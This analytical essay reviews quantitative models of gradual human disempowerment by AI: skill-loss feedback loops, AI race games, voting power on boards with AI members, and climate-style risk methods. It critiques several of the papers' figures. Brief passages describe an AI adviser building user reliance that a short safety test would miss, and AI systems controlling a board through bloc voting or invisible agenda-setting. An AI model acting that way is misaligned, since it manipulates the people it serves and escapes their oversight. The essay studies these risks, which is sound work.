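Some caseworkers at the benefits agency can decide claims without the AI system. Their number is a stock. Newly trained recruits flow into it, and people who retire or forget the rules flow out. If a tenth of these caseworkers retire or forget the rules each year and the agency trains ten new ones a year, their number settles at 100, where the inflow equals the outflow. If the agency trains only eight a year, the number settles at 80, and going back to ten eventually returns it to 100.

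The number settles because of a balancing loop, in which a change has effects that counteract it. Here, a smaller staff loses fewer people each year. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction. Suppose recruits have to learn from experienced colleagues, and an agency with fewer than 50 skilled caseworkers can train only two people a year, whatever its budget.

Now the agency cuts its training by one place at a time and lets the number of skilled staff settle after each cut. It falls from 100 to 90, 80, 70, 60 and then 50. The next cut is no larger than the others, but it takes the number below 50, so training drops to two recruits a year and the staff shrinks to 20. Restoring the old budget doesn't help, because 20 caseworkers can't teach ten recruits. The agency would have to bring in at least 30 experienced people from elsewhere.

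The tipping point in this example is fifty. Below that, the system moves to a different stable state and stays there even after the pressure ends. Modellers call this dependence on the past hysteresis. An analyst who looked for the cause in the last cut would find nothing unusual about that cut.

### A model of capability and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a model in which people lose skills by delegating and delegate more because they have lost skills. Human capability, *H*, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, *D*, both run from 0 to 1. The capability of the AI, *K*, stays fixed during a run. Two equations give the speed at which *H* and *D* change:

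dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first term of the first equation represents learning, at a rate set by α. People learn faster when they already know something (*H* + ε), more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − *H*), and only on the tasks they still do themselves (1 − *D*). The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people who know nothing start learning. The second term represents forgetting, which increases with how much people know and the share of tasks they delegate.

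In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, with a sensitivity of γ. The factor (1 − *D*)*D* slows the change when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates. The last term is social pressure from the average delegation of other people, D̄, which always pushes delegation up.

The equations have two stable states, one in which people are fully capable and delegate nothing, and another in which they delegate everything and can do nothing. Between the two is a saddle point, an equilibrium from which a small push can send the population toward either state. Which state a population reaches depends on which side of the saddle it starts from.

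A better AI moves the saddle closer to the capable state. The main simulations set γ and δ to the same value, so delegation (*D*) shrinks only while human skill (*H*) exceeds AI capability (*K*) by more than *D*. Skill also fades while people delegate, which narrows the gap between *H* and *K*. At the paper's baseline rates of learning and forgetting, fully skilled people with an AI at *K* = 0.85 drift back to doing their own work only if they start by delegating less than about 12 per cent of it. At *K* = 0.95 the limit is below 4 per cent. When *K* reaches 1, the saddle merges with the capable state, which stops being stable. Above that value, every population that delegates any work ends up dependent.

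Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people who follow these rules with some randomness, for 200 steps. Average final capability was above 0.80 whenever *K* was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and 0.16 at *K* = 0.90. They place the threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply as *K* increases.

They also tested a rule that people must do some tasks without AI. At *K* = 0.90, a 20 per cent rule raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as 92 per cent more capability, and elsewhere as preserving most capability, but the simulated people started at 0.8. Even a 40 per cent rule left them at 0.53.

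An obvious objection to the model is that people could use the time they save to become better at something else. In a version of the model with two skills, this worked as long as the AI was good at only one of them, but people lost both skills once it was good at both.

### Where the threshold comes from

The equations contain no threshold at 0.85, since the capable state is stable at every *K* below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in the simulation, which can push people out of the capable state, but their supplement also reports a threshold of 0.85 for the equations.

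The tipping point also depends on where the population starts. The simulated people begin with *H* near 0.8 and *D* near 0.1. With the published baseline rates, the saddle at *K* = 0.85 lies at about *H* = 0.94 and *D* = 0.09, so this population starts on the dependent side and would become dependent even without randomness. Solving the equations from the same start gives a tipping point at a *K* of about 0.75. The threshold stayed between 0.82 and 0.92 in the sensitivity tests, but those tests varied the rates and kept the starting point fixed.

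The simulation also includes occasional AI failures, which force people to practise, and a setting called scope, which is the share of tasks the AI can do. Park and colleagues use scope to explain why calculators did little harm, since a calculator is nearly perfect but covers about 1 per cent of mental work. But scope appears in neither equation, so readers can't use the equations to check how much of the 0.85 is due to it.

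The claim that dependence is almost irreversible has a similar weakness. According to the supplement, a population that had lost all its skill and then gave up AI completely would need about 2,000 time units to regain half its skill. The first equation gives about 92 units, because learning speeds up once people know a little. Under full delegation, capability takes about 100 units to fall from 1 to 0.05. Relearning is therefore no slower than forgetting, and recovering from a decade of delegation would not take the "centuries" of practice that the paper claims.

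People in this model stay dependent because they never stop delegating. Once they have no skill, even a poor AI outperforms them, and social pressure also encourages them to delegate. This is still a serious trap, and to escape it, people need a way to collectively stop using AI for long enough to relearn. If relearning were nearly impossible, society would instead have to prevent the loss of skill.

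### What the data can support

The forgetting rate β comes from studies of skill loss in education, medicine, navigation and aviation. Each calibration uses one measured decline over one period. For example, a 17 per cent fall in exam results after four sessions gives a β of 0.047 per session. Any decline would have produced some value of β, so the good fit in four fields is no evidence for the equations. Park and colleagues accept that these fits have no degrees of freedom.

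In the aviation study, 38 per cent of pilots failed a test, and the calibration treats this as a 38 per cent loss of capability. If most of those pilots had slipped to just below the pass mark, the average loss would be much smaller. The main simulation uses a β of 0.03 per step without defining the length of a step, so its results can't be matched to dates.

A larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school assessment, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The first equation accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. But the analysis uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and pupils with smartphones may still do the mathematics themselves. It also takes adoption as an input instead of calculating it with the second equation, so it doesn't test the loop between skill and delegation that produces the tipping point.

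The comparison with simpler curves is doubtful too. The equation has a BIC (a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better) of 521, against 541 for separate straight lines and 547 for exponential decay. The 521 is calculated with three parameters. But an equation for the speed of change also needs a starting score for each country, which the exponential model's 16 parameters already include. Counting those 15 starting scores would raise the equation's BIC to about 590, the worst of the three.

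*K* is also hard to measure. Park and colleagues divide an AI model's scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by those of human experts, and cap each ratio at 1. The average was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, which would mean that the world crossed the threshold more than three years ago. The cap also excludes the most important case, an AI that outperforms experts. Such an AI has a *K* above 1, where the equations leave only the dependent state. The paper describes the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model, which seems right.

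### When each person keeps their own skill

In the equations above, everyone has the same skill. Two later models represent individuals separately, and in both a population can return to independent work more easily.

In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) simulate people who work either alone or with AI and tend to copy whoever does better. The benefit of working alone depends on a person's skill and is at most 1. Working with AI brings a fixed benefit, minus a penalty that grows as more people use it, because their work becomes less original. Skill loss drives the reinforcing loop, and the penalty drives a balancing one.

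If the maximum penalty is 0.25 and people change only by copying others, there are two tipping points. Where everyone is skilled, the benefit of AI has to exceed 1 to attract anyone. Where everyone uses AI and has lost their skills, using AI yields the benefit minus 0.25 and working alone yields nothing, so people keep using AI until the benefit falls below 0.25. Between these two points, the population stays in whichever state it is already in. If a few people also switch at random, the range shrinks slightly, to between 0.33 and 0.92.

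That calculation gives people who work alone the population's average skill, but practice makes them better than average and therefore more attractive to copy. When Frigerio and colleagues allowed for this, with skills changing about as fast as habits, the range shrank to between 0.79 and 0.96. When skills changed nearly three times as fast as habits, the range disappeared. But the same conditions divide the population into people with high skills and people with almost none, so a society could avoid a general trap and still leave many of its members dependent.

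The balancing loop also depends on how much originality matters in the work, as it does for a novelist. A housing-benefit decision is no better for being unlike the others, so this penalty would not slow delegation at the agency, though complaints and appeals might if people still decided them.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studied a similar model, mostly without the originality penalty, and asked what it takes to reverse adoption. When he slowly raised the benefit of AI, more than half the population adopted it once the benefit passed 0.86. When he lowered the benefit again, the share using AI did not drop below half until the benefit had fallen below 0.45.

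A population returns to independent work if the few who give up AI regain enough skill to attract imitators before they relapse. For this to happen, the benefit of AI has to fall below a threshold that depends on how fast people relearn and hardly at all on how fast they forget. If people change only by copying, doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. Faster forgetting makes it easier to fall into dependence. At the agency, good retraining would therefore make it easier to go back to independent work, while regular practice on whole claims would mainly delay the need to go back.

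The outcome also depends on who has the remaining skill. Lambiotte compared populations in which 70 per cent of people used AI and average skill was 0.6. Some of these populations returned to independent work, while others ended with everyone using AI. Skill counted for about three times as much in people who worked without AI, because AI users kept losing theirs. An agency that monitored only its rate of AI use and its average test score could miss this difference.

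He did not calibrate the model against data, and the exact thresholds change if people imitate each other in a different way.

### Few models, mostly about skill

There are still few feedback models of dependence on AI, and most date from 2026. Frigerio and colleagues mention two. One, by Krakauer, describes a single user who relies more on a tool as his competence declines. In the other, by Solé and others, the use of language models spreads through social contact. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) mentions another, by Huang and Vishnoi, in which delegation and skill interact to produce lasting reliance. The simulation of Rasmussen's drift towards the safety boundary is a related model of workplace safety.

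Sahoo's model in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' subject, because its stock is an institution's capacity to contest AI recommendations. Each year the institution loses 8 per cent of this capacity if it delegates everything, and another 9 per cent if the capacity goes unused. With both losses, capacity halves in less than four years. Sahoo finds that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. With other rates this takes 8 to 12 or 40 to 50 years, and Sahoo treats the fact that the loss becomes irreversible in each case as a sign that the conclusion is robust.

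The equation has no term for recruiting or training, so capacity can never rise. The outcome is therefore built in, and changing the rates only changes when it happens. The model is meant to represent a feedback loop between delegation and lost capacity, but it doesn't specify how delegation responds to that loss. As evidence, Sahoo estimates that US federal spending on prevention fell from 150 billion dollars in 2007 to 92 billion in 2024. But he also describes the 2024 figure as 52 per cent of all federal spending, although the total was several trillion dollars.

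Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence through wages, taxes and votes, but none of the three skill models includes these. A population could lose a skill and keep its political power, as happened with mental arithmetic.

### From many runs to a probability

Unlike an event tree, a feedback model could estimate the probability that a system will cross a threshold by a given date. The analyst chooses the threshold and the date, then runs the model thousands of times, each time drawing a value for each uncertain rate from a range of plausible values. The estimate is the share of runs that cross the threshold by that date.

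In Lambiotte's simulations, the benefit of AI rises from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while, perhaps because prices are low, and then returns to 0.6. After 15 time units at the higher level, none of 20 runs stayed dependent on AI. After 16 units, 30 per cent did, and after 17, all of them did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, a time unit is a week, and about four months of low prices are enough to create lasting dependence.

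The critical period is 37, 21, 16, 13 or 11 weeks, depending on which of five forgetting rates applies. An analyst might think the five rates equally likely and treat each critical period as a sharp cut-off.

| Weeks of low prices | Forgetting rates that lead to lasting dependence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0 |
| 18 | Three of five | 0.6 |
| 30 | Four of five | 0.8 |
| 45 | All five | 1 |

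Almost all the uncertainty in this table comes from not knowing the forgetting rate rather than from chance within the runs, so measuring that rate would improve the estimate far more than running the simulation another thousand times.

The probability can then go into an ordinary PRA. Suppose a better-calibrated model gave a 0.6 chance that the agency's staff would depend on the AI system by 2030. If they do, reviewers miss a faulty update nine times in ten, and fallback staff fail to cope nine times in ten. If they don't, each of these two barriers fails one time in ten. The average failure probability for each barrier is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and an analyst who multiplied the two averages would get 0.34 for both failing together.

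The correct probability that both barriers fail after a faulty update is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1², or 0.49, because dependence weakens both at once. The analyst can calculate this by making dependence the first fork in the tree. With one faulty update every ten years, both barriers would fail about once in 20 years, compared with once in 1,000 years if the staff were certain to have kept their skills.

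Estimating a failure probability from a level of skill requires separate evidence. *H* is a single number, but *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* treats doing a task and overseeing it as separate abilities that need not change together. It describes two groups that are each right 68 per cent of the time without AI but would catch different AI mistakes. The group that makes the same mistakes as the AI would be a much worse barrier, even though *H* would be the same for both.

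The choice of equations can matter more than any of the rates. Suppose AI has spread widely and its benefit then falls to 0.6. In the version that Frigerio and colleagues base on average skill, the population stays dependent, because 0.6 lies between 0.33 and 0.92. In their version with individual skills, it recovers, because 0.6 is below 0.79. Over thousands of runs, the estimated probability of lasting dependence would be close to 1 in the first version and close to 0 in the second. An analyst who weighted the two equally would report about 0.5, and that figure would depend almost entirely on the weights.

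Monitoring could help even before anyone establishes which equations are right. A system near a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and Park and colleagues suggest monitoring skills for this slowdown. In their equations, a small rise in delegation among skilled people shrinks to about a third of its size in 13 steps when *K* is 0.85, but takes 40 steps to shrink that much when *K* is 0.95. The agency could record how long its caseworkers take to resume their usual share of decisions after a busy month in which the AI system took on extra claims. If they began to take longer, that would be a reason for concern, although a hiring freeze could produce the same pattern.

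## The case for modelling the actors: competition, delegation and voting power

A feedback model of the benefits agency can include pressure from the neighbouring agency that has already cut its waiting times, but the analyst has to assume how strong that pressure is. Some researchers therefore model the actors themselves. Each firm, state or person decides what to do given what the others do, and those decisions produce the overall result. Researchers at MIT, for example, model people who learn less because AI gives them accurate answers, which shrinks the shared stock of knowledge that their learning used to maintain. Park and colleagues' 100 simulated people also influence each other, but they don't compete. To study competition, researchers need a different kind of model, in which one actor's gain can be another's loss.

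### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

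A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

In the simplest case, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up could overtake by taking far fewer precautions. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety to Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At that level, overtaking is no longer worth the extra risk to the runner-up. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.1, and the race ends in disaster nine times in ten. The same team would have won if every team had taken full precautions.

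A µ of 2 means that capability can vary by twice as much as a team gains by dropping every precaution. With this µ and an *e* of 1, the formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only its own capability | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell whether the race is close has less reason to take risks. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. For example, if µ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 0.047 to 0.040. Reducing enmity always helps. With five teams and public information, reducing it from 1 to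 0.5 lowers the probability in the table from 0.67 to 0.45.

These probabilities are hard to use in an event tree because nobody has measured µ. With two teams, full information and an enmity of 1, the probability is 0.67 if µ is 1 and 0.23 if µ is 4. The model also ends in a sudden disaster, so it describes gradual disempowerment less well than it describes how rivals wear down each other's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet, in which each team cuts safety a little in response to the others. They calculate where the ratchet stops, but not how long it takes to get there.

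### Two firms that would both rather keep human review

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. A firm that skips precautions moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In one setting, the prize is worth 10,000, a careful firm needs 100 rounds to win it, and skipping precautions makes a firm 1.5 times as fast. A firm that always skips them has a 0.6 chance of a setback.

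Suppose the precaution is human review of an AI system's work. If both firms keep it, they share the prize and each earns an average of 50 a round. If only one cuts it, that firm takes two-thirds as long to win, which makes the prize worth 150 a round. It has a 0.4 probability of keeping its winnings, so it can expect 60, and the other firm gets nothing. If both cut review, each can expect 0.4 × 75 = 30. The table gives the first firm's payoff first and leaves out the small profits that firms make during the race.

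| | Second firm keeps review | Second firm cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps review | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| First firm cuts review | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

Each firm earns more by cutting review, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut it and earn 30, although each would earn 50 if neither did. Neither firm has made a mistake, and an analyst who studied only one of them would not find the cause of this outcome.

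The table also shows why the size of a penalty matters. If a regulator fines each firm 20 for cutting review, a firm whose rival still reviews would earn 40 by cutting review and 50 by keeping it, so two careful firms have no reason to change. But if both have already cut review, each earns 10 after the fine and would earn nothing by restoring review alone. A firm would restore review alone only if the fine were more than 30. As with the agency's lost trainers, the change is easier to prevent than to reverse.

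This result depends heavily on the assumption that the careful firm gets nothing even if its reckless rival suffers a setback. If the prize passed to the surviving firm instead, and setbacks were independent, keeping review against a rival that had cut it would be worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, while cutting it too would be worth 48. One firm would then keep review out of self-interest. The original assumption is reasonable if a setback discredits the whole industry, but less so if customers turn to the other supplier.

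Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory to study a population of 100 such players, who tend to copy whoever earns more. Let *p* be the probability of a setback and *s* the speed of a firm that skips precautions. In a short race, the players are better off if all of them are careful when

p > 1 − 1/s

but careful behaviour spreads by imitation only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the danger is enough to keep firms careful, and between the two thresholds they face a dilemma like the one in the table. Adding firms that start carefully and then copy their rival's last move didn't change the outcome of a short race, although this strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games. With more competitors, the dilemma covers a wider range, because a single reckless firm among many can win the race.

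The outcome also depends on the length of the race. If the prize is a million rounds away instead of a hundred, ordinary profits matter more than winning, and careful firms generally do better as long as setbacks or inspections are likely enough. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes leave firms alone or even encourage risk-taking.

That advice doesn't transfer easily to gradual disempowerment, because their measure of social welfare is the average payoff of the players. If the chance of a setback were only 0.1, two firms that both cut review would earn 67.5 each instead of 50, which is an improvement by that measure. The calculation would leave out the people who could no longer contest the firms' decisions. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, could be at its worst where firms risk least by cutting review.

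### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of this race on 338 people. Participants played in pairs and chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but increased the player's chance of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

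The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. People chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

In a further, unplanned analysis, people were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one. This held in both of the fullest statistical models (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002). The evidence was weaker for the effect of race position, which gives the paper its title. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead took fewer risks, but this was barely significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113).

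Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the choices. In the best fit, players copied success only very weakly and often switched strategy at random, so much of what people did counts as noise in the model. The experiment is still the best evidence here that people respond to a rival's recklessness as the race models assume. But the participants were individuals playing for a short time, while a company has a board, lawyers, customers and a lasting reputation.

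### A simulation of people who delegate

In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) simulated how people use AI. They used NetLogo, a program for modelling many individuals who each follow simple rules. Each of the 1,000 agents has six skills, scored from 0 to 1, and starts with some competence. At every step, each agent faces a random task and either does it alone or uses an AI system of fixed reliability.

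Agents improve the skills a task requires at a rate of 0.05 when they work alone and 0.00105, about a fiftieth as fast, when they work with AI. Repeated AI use also erodes skill. For example, an agent with a skill of 0.5 facing a task that requires 0.8 gains 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02 by doing it alone, but only about 0.0004 with AI, before any erosion.

The agents first work without AI, then with it, and finally on harder and less familiar tasks. The simulation periodically switches the AI off to measure what the agents can still do. Di Santi and Florida compared three regimes, with the basic rate of AI use set at 100, 50 or 0 per cent, and ran each 20 times under three combinations of settings.

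Agents who always used AI matched its performance but kept very little skill. Those who used it minimally kept the most skill but performed between a quarter and a third worse than the AI (two published measures of this gap differ). Agents with mixed use kept moderate skill and performed within 1 to 8 per cent of the AI, depending on the settings.

No regime did better than the human or the AI working alone, whichever was stronger. This remained true when Di Santi and Florida removed skill erosion. It follows from the rules, because an agent using AI produces what the AI would have produced, and an average of human and AI results can't exceed the better of them. When they added a term that let human skill improve the AI's work, the combination did better than either alone in 556 of 1,215 runs (46 per cent). That figure depends on the settings they chose to try, so it isn't the probability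 that real teams would benefit.

Di Santi and Florida's measure of skill loss also did not distinguish the regimes in one set of runs. Unaided performance changed at a rate of −0.0004 under full delegation and 0.0001 under the other two regimes, but the rate typically varied by almost 0.004 between runs of the same regime. They took their measurements near the end of each run, when the full delegators had probably lost almost all the skill they could lose. An agency that tracked only the rate of loss might see it return to zero and think the problem had gone away.

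Di Santi and Florida call the simulation a "stylized computational testbed" for their measures. They warn that it does not estimate how fast real people lose skills or come to rely on AI. Its agents also have no way to compete with each other, so it cannot show whether competition would push people from mixed use to full delegation.

The AI in this simulation has no aims, whereas *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* treats an AI adviser as an actor that earns approval in every round and can invest in making its user more reliant. In a worked example, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance if a session lasts sixteen rounds but not if it lasts fifteen, so a safety test with fifteen-round sessions would miss the behaviour. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, although the user does not get back what the adviser has already steered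 away.

### Who can carry a decision

People can also lose influence through changes in who has a say. In the RAND Corporation report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. On a five-person board that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten in total.

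Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their mix of humans and AI systems. They also describe three ways people could lose power. Organisations can remove people from decisions (disenfranchisement), give AI systems a say (AI enfranchisement), or let AI systems decide which options people see (agenda control).

Suppose the board keeps its five people and adds AI members with full votes.

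| AI members added | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 126 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

The five people keep their seats and votes as AI members are added. With four AI members, the people can still carry a decision without AI support, but only if all five agree. With five AI members, they can't do so even if they all agree, and with six, the AI members can carry a decision without any human support.

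The AI members may gain practical power much sooner than these counts suggest, because the counts treat them as separate voters. If two AI members run on the same model and always vote together, they need the support of only two of the five people. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, the AI members win 81 per cent of votes. Four AI members voting together win 97 per cent. Three reviewers who share their mistakes present the same problem. An analyst would have to look at voting records as well as the board's rules to find it.

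Disenfranchisement can be even less noticeable. If two of the original five people retire and the board doesn't replace them, any two of the remaining three can decide. If the board then gave one of those three seats to an AI system, either of the other two people could carry a decision with only the AI's support.

An AI system can also control an outcome without having a vote. Suppose two board members prefer option A to B and B to C, two prefer B to C and C to A, and the fifth prefers C to A and A to B. In head-to-head votes, A beats B three to two, B beats C four to one, and C beats A three to two. An AI system that picks which two options reach the board can therefore get any of the three adopted. Each of the board's ten all-human trios could still carry a vote, so the analyst would have to treat the shortlist as a separate decision that the AI system alone controls. In RAND's *Will We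 Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agenda control as "practically invisible", because people don't know about the options they never see.

The model has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from it. The AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly. These reasons are plausible, but they concern society rather than the mathematics of coalitions.

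The definition is also an unreliable warning sign on its own. A five-person board that requires unanimity has only one minimal decisive coalition, made up of all five members, but no AI system has any power over the board. The eleven-member board still has 462 such coalitions, even though its six AI members could win every vote by agreeing with each other. An analyst therefore has to check who belongs to the coalitions as well as how many there are.

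Moon and Boudreaux suggest setting minimum levels of human participation for important decisions. If every majority on the eleven-member board had to include at least three people, any three of the five people could block a proposal, but all five still couldn't pass one without an AI member's vote. This veto may therefore be enough to prevent a bad decision but not to reverse an earlier one.

### What calibration would require

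These models show that people can lose oversight or voting power through choices that make sense to whoever makes them. They also help compare remedies, such as a fine of 20 with a fine of 35, or a human veto with a human majority. None has been calibrated to real firms, so they give no estimate of how fast the loss would happen or how likely it is. A round of the race could represent a week or a generation of AI models, and Moon and Boudreaux's metrics describe a board on a given day but don't predict how many AI members it will have next year.

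The main obstacle is a lack of data. Han and his co-authors turned to theory in 2019 partly because data on the AI race were hard to get. A later research agenda, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), still finds few attempts to quantify the effects of proposed AI regulation. It also criticises existing race models for focusing on contests with a single winner and for leaving out users, whose trust could slow or speed up a race.

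The agenda proposes calibrating some models with experiments and field data, and using language models to simulate the decisions of AI companies. Simulated companies would be easier to study than real ones, but may not behave like them. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models played the same race as the 338 participants and followed more extreme policies.

An analyst calibrating even the two-firm table would need to know how much time a firm saves by cutting review, how much of the market it gains, how often it suffers a setback, and whether its rival then benefits. Firms could estimate the time saved from their own records, but they have little reason to publish it. The other three depend on what competitors and customers do.

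These models can also be used more roughly, with fewer numbers. Suppose an analyst thinks each of two firms has a 0.3 chance of cutting review within five years for its own reasons. If the firms are independent, the probability that both cut it is 0.09. If a firm that would otherwise have kept review has a 0.9 chance of following its rival, the probability rises to 0.09 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.47. The race models are a reason to include this dependence in an event tree, but the 0.9 would have to come from records of how real companies have responded to each other.

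## How disaster and climate science assess slow-onset hazards

Like gradual disempowerment, droughts and rising seas have no moment of onset, but governments still have to decide when to send food and how high to build a sea wall. The researchers who advise them have decades of records. Some of their methods turn a slow trend into a series of events, and others don't use events.

### Hazards that begin gradually

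The UN's disaster-risk office, UNDRR, distinguishes slow-onset from sudden-onset disasters. Its *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* defines a slow-onset disaster as one that "emerges gradually over time", such as drought, desertification or sea-level rise. A sudden-onset disaster, such as an earthquake or a flash flood, begins with a hazardous event. In 1992, a UN glossary still defined a hazard as a threatening event, a definition that fits desertification poorly. Some disaster researchers reject the distinction and regard every disaster as slow, because people become vulnerable to an earthquake over many years.

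*Slow Onset Events*, published by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), lists the eight that negotiators identified at the 2010 Cancun climate conference: rising temperatures, desertification, loss of biodiversity, land and forest degradation, glacial retreat, ocean acidification, sea-level rise and salinization. A background paper for a UNFCCC expert meeting argues that "processes", "hazards" or "impacts" would be a better term than "events". According to UNDRR's *Fast forwarding disaster tracking system to slow-onset events*, desertification has no clear start or end date, which makes its impact hard to assess.

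The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, allows a hazard to be a trend, so it does not need a starting event. Its guidance for authors, *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences. The risk from a changing climate depends on the hazard, on exposure (who and what is in harm's way) and on vulnerability (how badly they would be harmed). All three can change over time. A river may flood more often and still do less damage if people have moved away or receive better warnings.

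For the housing-benefit agency, the hazard would be the trend towards cheaper and more capable AI, exposure would be the share of claims that the AI system decides, and vulnerability would depend on whether anyone could decide them without it. The agency's risk can therefore rise even if the AI system doesn't change. When applied to a whole society, this scheme has the same weakness as barriers in an event tree, because people's ability to cope is also what they could lose.

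The IPCC later gave more weight to risks from people's responses to climate change. A response may fail, or it may do harm elsewhere, as when crops grown for fuel displace food crops. The tax-funded income that Kulveit and colleagues discuss may also do harm elsewhere.

Reisinger and colleagues also distinguish a risk from a trade-off, which is a harm certain to follow from a decision. If the agency's managers know that caseworkers will forget the rules once they stop deciding claims, the lost skill is a trade-off of delegation. The managers should weigh that loss when they decide whether to delegate, rather than list it as a risk.

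### Counting floods instead of centimetres

A rising sea does much of its damage through floods, and floods are events. Hunter (2012), in *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise*, shows how to convert one into the other. In many places, extreme water levels roughly follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for the largest values in a record. The average number of floods a year above a height *z* is then:

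N = exp((μ − z) / λ)

Here μ is the height that the water exceeds once a year on average, and the scale λ describes how much the extremes vary. Suppose λ is 0.1 m and a town builds a wall to the height of the 100-year flood, the level that the water exceeds once in 100 years on average. By this formula, the top of the wall is 0.46 m above μ. If the mean sea level rises by 0.3 m, μ rises by the same amount and the top of the wall is only 0.16 m above it. Water then comes over the wall exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, times as often.

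| Rise in mean sea level | Floods multiply by | The old 100-year flood now comes about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 2.7 | 37 years |
| 0.2 m | 7.4 | 14 years |
| 0.3 m | 20 | 5 years |
| 0.5 m | 148 | 8 months |

The result depends heavily on λ. Sydney has more than twice the tidal range of Fremantle, but its extremes vary less, with a λ of 0.06 m compared with 0.12 m. A 0.3 m rise in sea level would multiply the frequency of floods by about 148 in Sydney and 12 in Fremantle. Hunter found that a 0.5 m rise would typically multiply it by 16 to 1,600 across the world.

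Uncertainty about sea-level rise increases the expected number of floods. If the sea is equally likely to rise by 0.1 m or 0.5 m, the average rise is 0.3 m, but the expected number of floods goes up about 76-fold, compared with 20-fold for a certain rise of 0.3 m, because the higher rise adds far more floods than the lower rise avoids. A planner who wants no increase in flooding therefore has to raise the wall by more than the expected rise. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the extra height is σ²/2λ. For one projection with an expected rise of 0.54 m and a σ of 0.17 m, this is about 0.14 m where λ is 0.1 m.

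The method assumes that storms and tides will keep varying around mean sea level as they have in the past. The Met Office, which adopted it for the UK's climate projections, gives allowances only from 2040 onwards. Over shorter periods, natural fluctuations such as an 18.6-year tidal cycle may matter relatively more, according to its *Hunter-style Sea-Level Rise Allowances*.

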